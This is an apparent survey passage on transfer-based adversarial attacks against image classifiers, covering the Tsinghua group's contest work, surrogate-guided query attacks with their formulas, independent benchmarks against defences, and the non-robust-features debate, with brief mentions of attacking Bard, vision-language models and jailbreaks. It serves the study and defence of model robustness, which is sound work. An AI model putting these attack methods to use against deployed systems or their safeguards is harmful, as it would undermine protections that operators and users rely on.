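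Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct label but does little to control how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Pang and colleagues trained networks to divide it evenly, which packs the clean images of each class into a narrow region of the last hidden layer. A detector then rejects any image whose representation in that layer is far from those of the training images.

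A revised version of the paper tests how well attacks transfer from a 32-layer ResNet to a 56-layer one when they try to fool both the classifier and the detector. Fewer than 15% of the resulting images fooled the target on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and fewer than 50% did on MNIST. The researchers considered this poor transfer a strength of their defence. The paper first appeared in June 2017, but this version cites work from 2018, so the test may have been done after the contest.

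In August 2017, Dong, Su and colleagues used transfer as a tool in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They tested whether single neurons really detect objects such as bird heads, as earlier researchers had claimed. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they made ten targeted adversarial versions, each aimed at a label to which the networks gave a very low probability. They computed the changes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together to find mistakes that different models share, which should also be more likely to transfer.

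One VGG-16 neuron responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network mislabelled as birds, but not to the pictures that actually contained birds. The researchers concluded that such neurons respond to whatever patches lead to a particular label. This finding concerns the three networks they had attacked, so it doesn't depend on the images transferring to other networks. The attack added up the networks' losses, whereas the later momentum attack added up their logits.

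The contest dates only partly support the claim that the interest came first. Kurakin and colleagues announced the contest in May 2017 and launched it in early July. Pang's paper appeared between those dates, and the interpretability paper appeared between the first and second development rounds. The group was therefore working on adversarial examples before it won anything, and probably before it had heard of the contest. But neither paper is about transfer itself. The group's first paper on transfer, which presented the momentum attack, came out of the contest.

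### Who carried on

The organisers' chapter lists the same six people for TSAIL's attacks and its defence: Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Pang, Zhu and Xiaolin Hu. According to the conference's listing for the session, *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), Dong, Liao and Pang spoke for the winners of both the attack and defence contests. Su was not on the team list, but he co-wrote the momentum paper.

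Dong and Zhu appear on the translation-invariant paper and on all of the group's later transfer papers discussed below, but Liao, Liang and Hu appear on none of them. The group's continued work on transfer therefore came from one part of the winning team, centred on Zhu and on Dong, who was then a student.

The momentum paper, the later version of Pang's defence paper and a 2019 paper on queries all acknowledge the same two grants from China's national science foundation, the same Beijing grant and the same NVIDIA programme. This shows steady support for research on both attacks and defences, but not that any funder asked for work on transfer.

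In 2018 the team also won a live contest at the security conference DEF CON, where entrants could not query one another's models. According to a poorly machine-translated article on a site run by Alibaba Cloud, the team credited its win partly to attacking several networks at once. The article also describes the team's defences, which included the method from Pang's paper.

### A contest that allowed queries

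The next NeurIPS contest changed the rules by letting each attack send up to 1,000 images to the model it was attacking, which returned only a label (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). The images were 64 by 64 pixels, and attackers scored by making the change as small as possible in L2 norm. The organisers thought the 2017 format had made defence too easy, because images made to fool models in general are much easier to resist than images made for one particular model.

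Dong and Shuyu Cheng came second in the untargeted track. Their attack used transfer only to get started:

1. They made an adversarial image on a network that the organisers had supplied and used it as the starting point.
2. At each query they moved the image slightly towards the original and added a random change. If the target still gave a wrong label, they kept the result.
3. They drew each random change on a 10 by 10 grid, enlarged it to 40 by 40 pixels and placed it in the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is. This left far fewer numbers to search over.
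4. They kept a record of which directions had worked and sampled more heavily from those.

### Using a surrogate's gradient to guide queries

Cheng, Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu then used the surrogate at every step of the attack in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019). They judged the success rates of pure transfer attacks unsatisfactory, because an attacker who cannot query the target cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient points in a direction that doesn't fool it.

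Their attack needs the target's loss $f(x)$, which an attacker can calculate if the target returns probabilities. The attacker can then measure how steeply the loss rises in any direction $u$ by moving the image a tiny distance $\sigma$ that way and querying again. Doing this for $q$ random directions of length 1 gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i, y)-f(x,y)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

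The attacker uses $\hat g$ in place of the real gradient in an ordinary iterative attack. The estimate is poor because the number of dimensions $D$ is large, at 268,203 for a 299×299 colour image. Cheng and colleagues derived the expected error of such estimates, and their formula implies that $q$ random directions recover only about $q/(D+q-1)$ of the gradient's squared length. With $q = 50$, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.014.

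A surrogate offers a better guess. Let $v$ be its gradient, scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between $v$ and the target's gradient. Cheng and colleagues tilt every random direction towards $v$:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; \xi_i$$

Here $\xi_i$ is a random direction at right angles to $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how far the attacker trusts the surrogate. They worked out the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the expected error. With $M = D+2q-2$, it is

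$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \frac{1}{M} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)(\alpha^2 M-1)}{2\alpha^2 Dq-\alpha^4 DM-1} & \text{in between} \\[8pt] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{M}\end{cases}$$

The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it cheaply. One query gives the slope along $v$. To get the length of the target's gradient, the attacker measures the slopes $s_1,\dots,s_S$ along $S$ random directions and uses

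$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} s_j^2}$$

because the squared slope along a random direction is, on average, $1/D$ of the gradient's squared length. Dividing the slope along $v$ by this length gives $\alpha$. Ten random directions were enough, and they repeated the length measurement only every ten steps.

With $D = 268{,}203$ and $q = 50$, the best choice under the formula is to use the surrogate's gradient alone, without the 50 queries, whenever $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.019, which is a very low threshold. Liu and colleagues had found the gradients of different networks to be almost at right angles, but in this many dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.002. A surrogate with $\alpha = 0.05$ would look nearly useless on a plot, yet an attacker would need about 670 random queries per step to do as well.

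$\lambda^*$ is the best value for this way of sampling, but other ways of using the queries do better. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01. The surrogate alone gives a cosine of 0.010, 50 random directions give about 0.014, and the optimal mixture gives about 0.015. An attacker who used one query on $v$ and 49 on directions at right angles to it and to one another, then added up the results, would get about 0.017. The mixture does worse because each of its directions combines $v$ with random noise, and a single query cannot separate the two.

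### How many queries the surrogate saved

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. They used untargeted attacks and limited the L2 norm of the change to the equivalent of a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels. Each attack could use at most 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks. For the "coarse" columns, they enlarged the random directions from a 50 by 50 grid, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

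| Target | Random directions | Random, with surrogate | Coarse random directions | Coarse, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

Each of these attacks succeeded on at least 97.7% of images, so their average query counts are comparable. Using the surrogate cut queries by 43% to 61% with plain random directions and by 29% to 46% with coarse ones. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, the only target from the surrogate's own family. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 worked worse than the calculated one on all three networks. As an attack went on, the surrogate's gradient became less aligned with the target's, and the calculated $\lambda$ decreased too.

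The main results don't include a pure transfer attack with the same budget, so it's unclear how many images needed queries only to check that the transferred version had worked.

They then attacked three defences, using the blurred gradient from their translation-invariant attack as the guide. Plain random directions beat the random-resizing defence on only 19.5% of images, presumably because the target's answers changed from one query to the next. Using the surrogate raised the success rate to 60.4%. It also raised the rate against JPEG compression from 41.5% to 61.4%, but against TSAIL's own denoiser only from 50.3% to 51.4%. Coarse directions raised the rate against the denoiser to 83.7% without a surrogate.

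Other researchers soon treated the method as a standard component. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) describes running it with guides from a version of the momentum attack and from the researchers' own newer attack, using the guides only in the last five steps. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of recent black-box attacks, also includes it.

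### Targets, ensembles and models that read images

The group later returned to problems the contest had left open, starting with targeted transfer. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021), Xiao Yang, Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu replaced the step-by-step attack with a trained network that takes an image and a target label and produces the change to the image in one pass. Because the label is an input, a single network can serve many target labels.

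The group returned to ensembles in 2023 with *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, in which Huanran Chen, Dong, Su, Zhu and others looked for weaknesses common to all the surrogates. The same year, many of them tested transferred images on a commercial chatbot in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* In *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Chen, Dong, Zhu and others studied how attack success grows as the attacker adds surrogates.

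Pang and Chao Du, a co-author of his 2017 defence paper, both left for Sea AI Lab in Singapore. There they contributed to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which made images on publicly available models, transferred them to models that answer questions about pictures, and used queries to improve the images. It combined surrogates and queries as in 2019, but against a new kind of target. Pang and Du have since worked on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training.

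### Why the group kept at it

The contest is the obvious explanation for why the group began working on transfer. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues aimed to attack a model without querying it. They dismissed Papernot and colleagues' substitute method because it needs the target's full confidence scores and a huge number of queries, which they called impractical in real applications. The 2017 rules banned queries anyway. The 2018 contest allowed them, and within a year the same researchers had published an attack that needs confidence scores and hundreds of queries per image. The new attack partly answered their objection about the number of queries, but not the one about scores. Their choices look more like responses to the rules than a settled view of what real attackers can do.

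The contests explain less about what came later. The group had no prize to compete for when it worked on targeted transfer in 2021. The Huazhong researchers who devised the Nesterov and variance-tuning attacks did not co-write the organisers' chapter, so a high place in the contest wasn't necessary for taking up the subject. But Xie and several members of the runner-up defence team later published a transfer attack. Perhaps taking part mattered more than winning, though two teams are far too few to test this.

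The researchers usually say that black-box attacks are the practical way to test systems whose weights are secret. This fits their work on Bard well but their earlier work less well, since nearly all the earlier targets were public networks that they could have attacked directly. The argument is also weak evidence of motive, because almost everyone in the field opens papers with it. And if the aim is to evaluate a closed system that accepts queries, Brendel and colleagues had a good case that attacks tailored to that system are the harder test. Transfer has the advantage when queries cost money, trigger an alarm or return too little information, as with a chatbot that answers in prose and gives no probabilities.

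Open code probably helps explain why other groups took up the Tsinghua attacks, but it is the weakest of the usual explanations for why the Tsinghua group itself kept working on transfer. Dong and colleagues published their two contest attacks and wrote that they hoped others would use them as a benchmark. The later attacks from Johns Hopkins and Huazhong all keep the momentum update and report their gains over it. But the runner-up's code was public too, and its attack had done much better in the worst case. MI-FGSM's simplicity was probably a bigger advantage, since anyone can add its two lines to an existing attack. None of this explains why its inventors stayed with the subject. Being the baseline may have brought them students, citations and funding, but I know of no evidence that it did, and the same could be suggested about any successful paper.

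The documents establish the order of events and who was involved. The group worked first on adversarial examples, then on the contest, and then on transfer as a subject in itself, and Dong and Zhu took part throughout. A simpler account fits this record as well as the others do. In it, Dong's early paper as a student succeeded and left obvious unsolved problems, which he and his supervisor, Zhu, worked through with new students. Telling these accounts apart would require something the publications don't provide, such as the group's plans from early 2017 or a comparable group that entered the contest and lost.

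### Whether transfer was their signature

Transfer can fairly be called a signature of the Tsinghua group in the sense that the group returned to it for years. The 2018 contest is good evidence that it did not set the group apart, because every leading attack there relied on surrogates. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal, who won the untargeted track, took directions from a collection of surrogate networks and searched along each for the point where the target model's prediction changed. The winners of the targeted track, from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, trained their own surrogates.

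The closest parallel is the entry by Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, of the Munich institute fortiss, who came second in the targeted track. At each step they biased their random search directions towards a surrogate's gradient, which is the central idea of Cheng and colleagues' paper. Brunner and Diehl set the strength of the bias by hand, but their attack needed only the label the target model predicted, while the Tsinghua version needed the loss. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this work and a method by Niru Maheswaranathan and others, which they call similar but independent, that uses surrogate gradients in the same way for general optimisation. At least three groups therefore reached the idea at about the same time. The Tsinghua researchers' own contribution was the formula for $\lambda^*$.

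Papernot and colleagues had already combined transfer and queries in 2016, though in a different way from the Tsinghua paper. *Back in Black* is therefore too generous in crediting the Tsinghua paper with proposing the combination.

By 2026, combining transfer with queries had become common. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that brings outside knowledge into query attacks. CGAttack learns from surrogates what successful changes tend to look like, transfers part of what it has learned and adjusts the rest with queries. DifAttack trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the adversarial part of an image from its visible content, then uses queries to alter only the adversarial part. Other methods use image-generating models for guidance and need no surrogate classifier.

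## Independent tests under equal conditions

Most of the success rates reported so far come from the people who invented the attacks, and each group chose its own images, targets and settings. Since 2023, researchers have also re-implemented the published attacks and run them side by side. The largest of these tests is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which covers more than a hundred attacks. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a smaller project with open code for ten attacks.

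The 2026 benchmark is independent of the Tsinghua group, but its first author, Xiaosen Wang, devised variance tuning with Kun He and co-wrote the papers on several other attacks in its tables.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues computed adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other undefended networks and five defences. Three of the seven are convolutional (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3), and four are vision transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The attacks used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps.

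The benchmark's own average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate. The averages in the last three columns of the table are calculated from the benchmark's rates for each model, and the gradient counts are those of the original attacks.

| Attack | Gradients per step | All 13 models | Without the surrogate | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
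| FGSM | 1 (single step) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 27.7% | 21.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Nesterov | 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Translation invariance | 1 | 38.8% | 33.9% | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| Scale invariance | 5 | 47.9% | 43.5% | 62.2% | 38.3% |
| Input diversity | 1 | 49.6% | 45.6% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Variance tuning | 21 | 52.7% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
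| OPS | not given | 91.2% | 90.4% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

OPS, the best attack that transforms the input, accumulates gradients over several randomly perturbed and transformed copies of the image. MEF, the best attack that changes only how the gradient is computed, searches for flat maxima and averaged 77.5%.

The published averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which hides some of the differences between attacks. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images and FGSM on only 49.2%, so their averages are less than three points apart. FGSM did better on each of the other 12 models, by an average of seven points.

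The benchmark confirms that MI-FGSM beats I-FGSM at ten steps, the setting that Zhang and colleagues had found to suit I-FGSM badly.

Attacks computed on ResNet-50 did much worse on transformers than on other convolutional networks. MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of the images and ViT on 14.5%. Since the momentum paper tested only convolutional networks, its success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack works on today's wider range of models. The difference is smaller for newer attacks and nearly disappears with OPS.

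### Errors on clean images

The benchmark's success rate counts every image that the target mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without an attack. None of the benchmark's tables has a row for unaltered images. This hardly matters for most of the targets but matters a lot for two of the defences.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Randomised smoothing | TSAIL's denoiser | NRP | DiffPure |
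|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Translation invariance | 41.7% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| Input diversity | 41.4% | 28.8% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| Variance tuning | 41.9% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial changes from images. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators, to remove both the noise and the adversarial change.

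I-FGSM scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained network, higher than its 36.5% on undefended VGG-16. Momentum added 21 points on VGG-16 but only one on the adversarially trained network. The benchmark's lowest score for a non-targeted attack on the adversarially trained network was 38.4%, by ADA, which fooled TSAIL's denoiser on just 1.4% of the images. The simplest explanation is that the adversarially trained network mislabels a little over a third of these images without any attack. If its clean error is about 38%, MI-FGSM fooled it on only about 4% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and OPS on about 37%.

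Rates on randomised smoothing start from a similar level, about 26%. These two columns therefore raise every weak attack's average by several points and make the weak attacks look more alike than they are. The denoiser and the ordinary networks can't have high error rates on the clean images, since some attacks scored so low on them (I-FGSM scored 7.5% on ViT, for example).

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier benchmark, TA-Bench, which avoids this problem by keeping only images that all its target models label correctly. It has 5,000 such images and tests more than 30 methods with a budget of 8 and 100 steps. Ten networks take turns as surrogate and target, and 15 more serve only as targets. The paper reports the targets' remaining accuracy, which is subtracted from 100 below to give success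 rates.

### Where blurring the gradient helps

Translation invariance is the clearest example of an attack whose value depends on the target. In the 2026 benchmark, it more than doubled MI-FGSM's success rate against DiffPure and raised it by 7.5 points against the denoiser and 5 against randomised smoothing. It lowered the success rate by 2 points against NRP and by 3 to 9 points against three of the four transformers. On the ordinary convolutional networks, its effect ranged from a small gain to a loss of 6.5 points.

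*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks published between 2018 and 2023 against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image service, and found translation invariance consistently worse than input diversity. In the 2026 results, translation invariance was also worse against all seven ordinary networks, but it did better than input diversity against two defences, DiffPure and randomised smoothing. Dong and colleagues' 2019 tests on defences had also favoured translation invariance.

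Li and colleagues compared blurring the gradient with shifting the image itself, which the blur is meant to approximate. Shifting made a stronger attack, so their benchmark, TA-Bench, uses it. This is consistent with the weakness in the derivation of the blur. Shifting is the better choice against ordinary networks, but TA-Bench didn't test it against defences.

### Several surrogates

For the ensemble tests, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. They compared plain averaging of the four with the common weakness attack, from the Tsinghua group's 2023 paper on ensembles, which looks for points where the loss is flat and the maxima of different surrogates lie close together. Plain averaging scored 66.8% over the 13 models, and the common weakness attack scored 59.7%. Over the nine models that were not surrogates, the gap was wider, 52.2% against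 43.2%.

The common weakness attack also fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of the images, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging. Ten steps may therefore have been too few for it, or its settings may not have suited this group of surrogates. The result is a reason to doubt that the attack generally improves on plain averaging, but it comes from a single configuration, and the attack may do better in others.

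The table from Wang and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that simple equal weighting is suboptimal and that four listed methods do better. Three of the four, including the common weakness attack, scored below equal weighting, and the fourth, AdaEA, beat it by 0.3 points. The only clear improvement came from MBA, a method outside that list, which scored 74.1%. MBA fine-tunes a surrogate once, samples many slightly different versions of it and attacks them together.

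MBA also did best in its category on TA-Bench, which its developers wrote. That result alone might look like favouritism, but the 2026 benchmark confirms it separately.

### Targeted attacks

Even with 300 steps, most targeted attacks did poorly on networks outside the surrogate's family. Those that did well on ordinary networks rarely succeeded against most of the defences. Apart from OPS, no attack made the adversarially trained network or randomised smoothing return the chosen label for more than 0.4% of the images, and none exceeded 2.9% against DiffPure. Few of these successes can be ordinary mistakes, because a clean image rarely gets the chosen label.

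TSAIL's denoiser was the exception. The L2T attack, which learns a combination of image transformations as it runs, made the denoiser return the chosen label for 86.8% of the images. The rates on ordinary convolutional networks were similar (79.4% to 88.6%, excluding the surrogate), so the 2017 winner offered almost no protection. The rate on ViT was 41.5%.

L2T had the highest average of any targeted attack, 56.6%, although it was designed for non-targeted use. The benchmark's discussion instead ranks Everywhere Attack first among input transformations. That method was designed for targeted attacks and averaged 41.3%, and L2T matched or beat it on all 13 models.

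OPS averaged 37.7%, less than L2T. Unlike the other attacks, it produced the chosen label more often against the adversarially trained network (45.2%) and DiffPure (39.1%) than against the seven ordinary networks (13.0% to 34.3%). Perhaps its changes contain visible features of the chosen class, which adversarially trained networks and purifiers both tend to preserve. The benchmark's conclusion that targeted attacks do little against defences holds for every attack tested except OPS.

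### Unequal computation

Wang and colleagues note that several later attacks fail to beat variance tuning, and they blame unfair comparisons in the papers that introduced those attacks. In their table of gradient-based methods, ten of the 21 attacks listed after variance tuning scored lower than it did. Some of the ten are just weak. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign step with a smoother function, needs the same computation per step as MI-FGSM but scored 36.3%, two points lower.

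But the benchmark fixes the number of steps, and variance tuning computes 21 gradients at each step. An attack that computes one gradient per step might match its success rate if given the same total computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use, but their own tables of success rates don't include it.

Li and colleagues ran a comparison that was missing from the variance-tuning paper. They gave an ordinary attack the same kind of random noise and the same number of gradients per step as variance tuning, and averaged the gradients. This baseline beat variance tuning on average over the ten surrogates, and again under an L2 budget. Two other methods that average gradients over altered copies, IR and TAIG, also lost to baselines of this kind. Li and colleagues concluded that the gains may come mostly from the altered copies and the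 averaging, rather than from the ideas the methods were named for. The delayed correction that distinguishes variance tuning from plain averaging therefore appears unnecessary. The 2026 benchmark has no row for plain averaging over noisy copies, so its 52.7% is best read as a score for averaging in general.

Zhao and colleagues found the same problem among input transformations. Papers on later methods had compared attacks that used several copies of the image with earlier ones that used one. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number of copies. Input diversity, the earliest method in the group, then beat all the others, including scale invariance, variance tuning and Admix, which mixes a faint second picture into the image.

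The 2026 figures are consistent with this. Input diversity, which computes one gradient per step, scored higher than scale invariance, which computes five. DEM, which extends input diversity to several resized copies, reached 68.1% and beat seven of the 15 input transformations listed after it. The best of the newer transformations, such as L2T (76.4%) and OPS, scored higher than DEM, but they appeared too late to be included in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Among the attacks in the first table, input diversity is the best choice for an attacker with little computing power.

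Tao and colleagues' tests of their late-2025 variants show that attacks with the same number of steps can take very different amounts of computation. They generated adversarial images on ResNet-34 using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8. NCS, the strongest existing method they tested, fooled Inception v3 on 62.8% of the images and took 288.4 seconds, while MI-FGSM fooled it on 36.8% and took 20.9 seconds. In the time NCS took, MI-FGSM could have computed about 14 times as many gradients and averaged them over altered copies of each image.

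Tao and colleagues' own replacement for the sign function adds almost no computation but improves transfer only slightly. In their main comparison, on seven unseen models, their version of MI-FGSM gained 0.4 to 4.3 points and their version of NCS gained 1.6 to 3.0. The largest gain, 4.3 points on the convolutional network DenseNet-121, comes from two figures that also appear in a second table under VGG-16, so one table may contain a copying error. With 1,000 images, gains of one or two points are near the limit of what a single test can detect, although nearly all the differences were in the same direction.

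### Weak baselines

A new attack can also look better than it is when its paper adds it to I-FGSM, which transfers so badly that nearly anything improves on it. Li and colleagues therefore searched for a stronger baseline. They tried combining momentum with altered copies of the image, using one altered copy at each step. The best combination added noise to the image, randomly dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and padded the image, shifted it, and used a variant of Nesterov's method. Averaged over all surrogates, it fooled the other networks 57.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM. It computes 100 gradients in 100 steps, fewer than half as many as variance tuning computes in ten steps.

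Replacing the Nesterov variant with ordinary Nesterov or MI-FGSM changed the rate by at most 0.04 points, so the three ways of using past gradients are interchangeable once the image copies are varied enough. Adding scaled copies to the combination lowered the rate to 56.9%, and adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%, although both methods had looked useful on their own.

The choice of baseline also reversed some rankings. NAA, a 2022 method that weakens the middle-layer features contributing most to the correct label, raised the average success rate from 8.4% to 27.4% when added to I-FGSM. This was the largest gain of any method that changes the gradient computation and works on all ten surrogates. Adding NAA to the best combination gave 57.4%, slightly less than the combination alone. FIA, a related 2021 method, raised the rate by 11.5 points when added to I-FGSM but lowered it by 11.7 points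 when added to the best combination.

The same thing happened to DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it and had the second-highest average in the 2026 benchmark, 86.4%. It was also one of only two attacks that scored far above the floor on the adversarially trained network, with 70.8%. In TA-Bench, DRA on ResNet-50 fooled the other networks 51.5% of the time with I-FGSM. Adding the image alterations lowered this to 48.9%, while the same alterations on the untouched ResNet-50 reached 64.3%. The two benchmarks don't strictly conflict, because TA-Bench's targets were all undefended and its budget was half as large. But an attacker who wanted to fool ordinary networks would do better to use the alterations without the fine-tuning. The 2026 benchmark tested each method separately, so its tables don't show this.

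Testing methods separately also shows what each one contributes. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing an attack with others in its own category under matched settings before combining it with methods from other categories. They judged only about half of the transfer comparisons in earlier work to be fair. They also recommend plotting success against the number of steps, because extra steps sometimes reduced transfer for attacks that stabilise the gradient, such as MI-FGSM. At a single fixed number of steps, one attack may not have converged while another has already begun to overfit.

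### Easy targets

The rest of the distortion comes from researchers' choice of target models. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues combined the image alterations with SGM, which changes how gradients pass through a network's skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack fooled VGG-19 on 97.3% of the images and Inception v3 on 92.1%. It succeeded only 51.7% to 63.2% of the time on four transformers, so a paper that tested only the older networks would have overstated how well the attack transfers.

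The choice of surrogate also matters. In tests by Li and colleagues, SGM run on a transformer, ViT-B, fooled the convolutional networks 62.8% to 71.7% of the time. Transformers made better surrogates than convolutional networks for many of the attacks in TA-Bench, so a benchmark that uses only ResNet-50 may underestimate a well-equipped attacker. But ViT-B and two transformers with the same architecture but different training gave quite different results as surrogates, so one ViT can't represent all transformers.

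In Xie and colleagues' re-run of the 2017 contest, adding input diversity to MI-FGSM raised its average success rate by only 6.6 points, to 73.0%. The rate rose by about 16 points on the top three defences but fell by about 2.6 points on the three easier targets, which were also surrogates. Including the easier targets in the average hid most of the improvement. All six targets were based on networks from 2017 or earlier, so the result shows little about newer ones.

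Small details of the test can also help the attacker:

- Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before labelling it, and many papers skipped this. When Li and colleagues put it back, I-FGSM's success rate from ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, which removed about one success in eight.
- Some papers test adversarial images as unrounded numbers, which no image file can hold. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images in an ordinary format first.
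- The standard ResNet models now come with newer weights that resist attacks better, because their developers trained them with more heavily altered images. Wang and colleagues recommend using these, since older weights flatter the attack.

### Attacks under the same cap are not equally visible

All of these comparisons give each attack the same cap on how much any pixel may change. Chen and colleagues had shown that attacks under the same cap can differ greatly in the total size of the change. Zhao and colleagues extended this to five measures of visibility and a user study. Almost every transfer attack produced more visible changes than PGD, a version of I-FGSM that starts from a random point near the original image. The attacks also left such distinctive marks that Zhao and colleagues could identify which one had been used from the images alone.

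Tao and colleagues report their own visibility scores, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far a set of altered images departs statistically from the originals. Lower scores are better. I-FGSM scored 11.7, MI-FGSM 30.3, their variant of MI-FGSM 34.6 and NCS 60.7. Part of the variant's small gain in transfer may therefore come from making larger changes, though they present it as keeping changes hard to see. In their results, the momentum attacks that transferred best also altered the images most.

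## Experiments on why different networks share weaknesses

The benchmarks measure how often attacks transfer, but the networks they use have too much in common to show why. To look for causes, researchers have varied the architecture, training data or training method one at a time, or built training sets in which only the adversarial changes carry useful information.

### Training a network on mislabelled images

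*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns from the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and a useful feature as one whose number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make within the budget, and non-robust if the attacker can cancel or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will rely as readily on faint patterns that people don't notice as on ears or a tail. On this account, an adversarial change alters the faint patterns, and it transfers because other networks rely on them too.

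Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they computed a small change that made this network return the next class in the list. The root-mean-square change was at most about 2.3 brightness levels.
3. They relabelled the altered image with that next class, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
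4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of its training images was paired with the wrong labels, so a network that had learned to recognise cats by their shape would have called them deer. The new network could beat guessing only by learning from the small changes. When the team chose the new labels at random, so that they were unrelated to the visible content, accuracy was 63.3%.

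The changes cannot exploit only quirks of the first network, because then nothing learned from them would have worked on real photographs.

In another experiment, the team altered the training data to make networks harder to fool. For each image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded almost as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that kept 48.2% accuracy under a small attack, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, accuracy was 0.8%. Adversarial training itself reached 82.5%. The same training procedure can therefore produce a fragile or a fairly robust network, depending on the data.

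The paper's direct evidence on transfer is weaker. The team trained five architectures on the relabelled set. The architectures that then classified real images more accurately were also the ones whose ordinarily trained versions were fooled more often by attacks made on the ResNet-50. The hypothesis predicts this, but the correlation rests on five points, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

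### The published replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, together with the MIT team's answers. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether visible features had leaked into the small changes. He trained a linear classifier on each relabelled set using only ten provably robust features. On the randomly relabelled set it reached 23.5% accuracy on real images, so part of the paper's 63.3% probably comes from robust features. Goh compares his figure with 88%, which seems to be the paper's result for ImageNet. On the set labelled with the next class it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the paper's 43.7% result on that set is safer evidence for non-robust features.

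Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing that another network can use. His attack pushes one ResNet-18, $f$, towards a chosen label while holding ten other ResNet-18s, $f_i$, to the correct one. It minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

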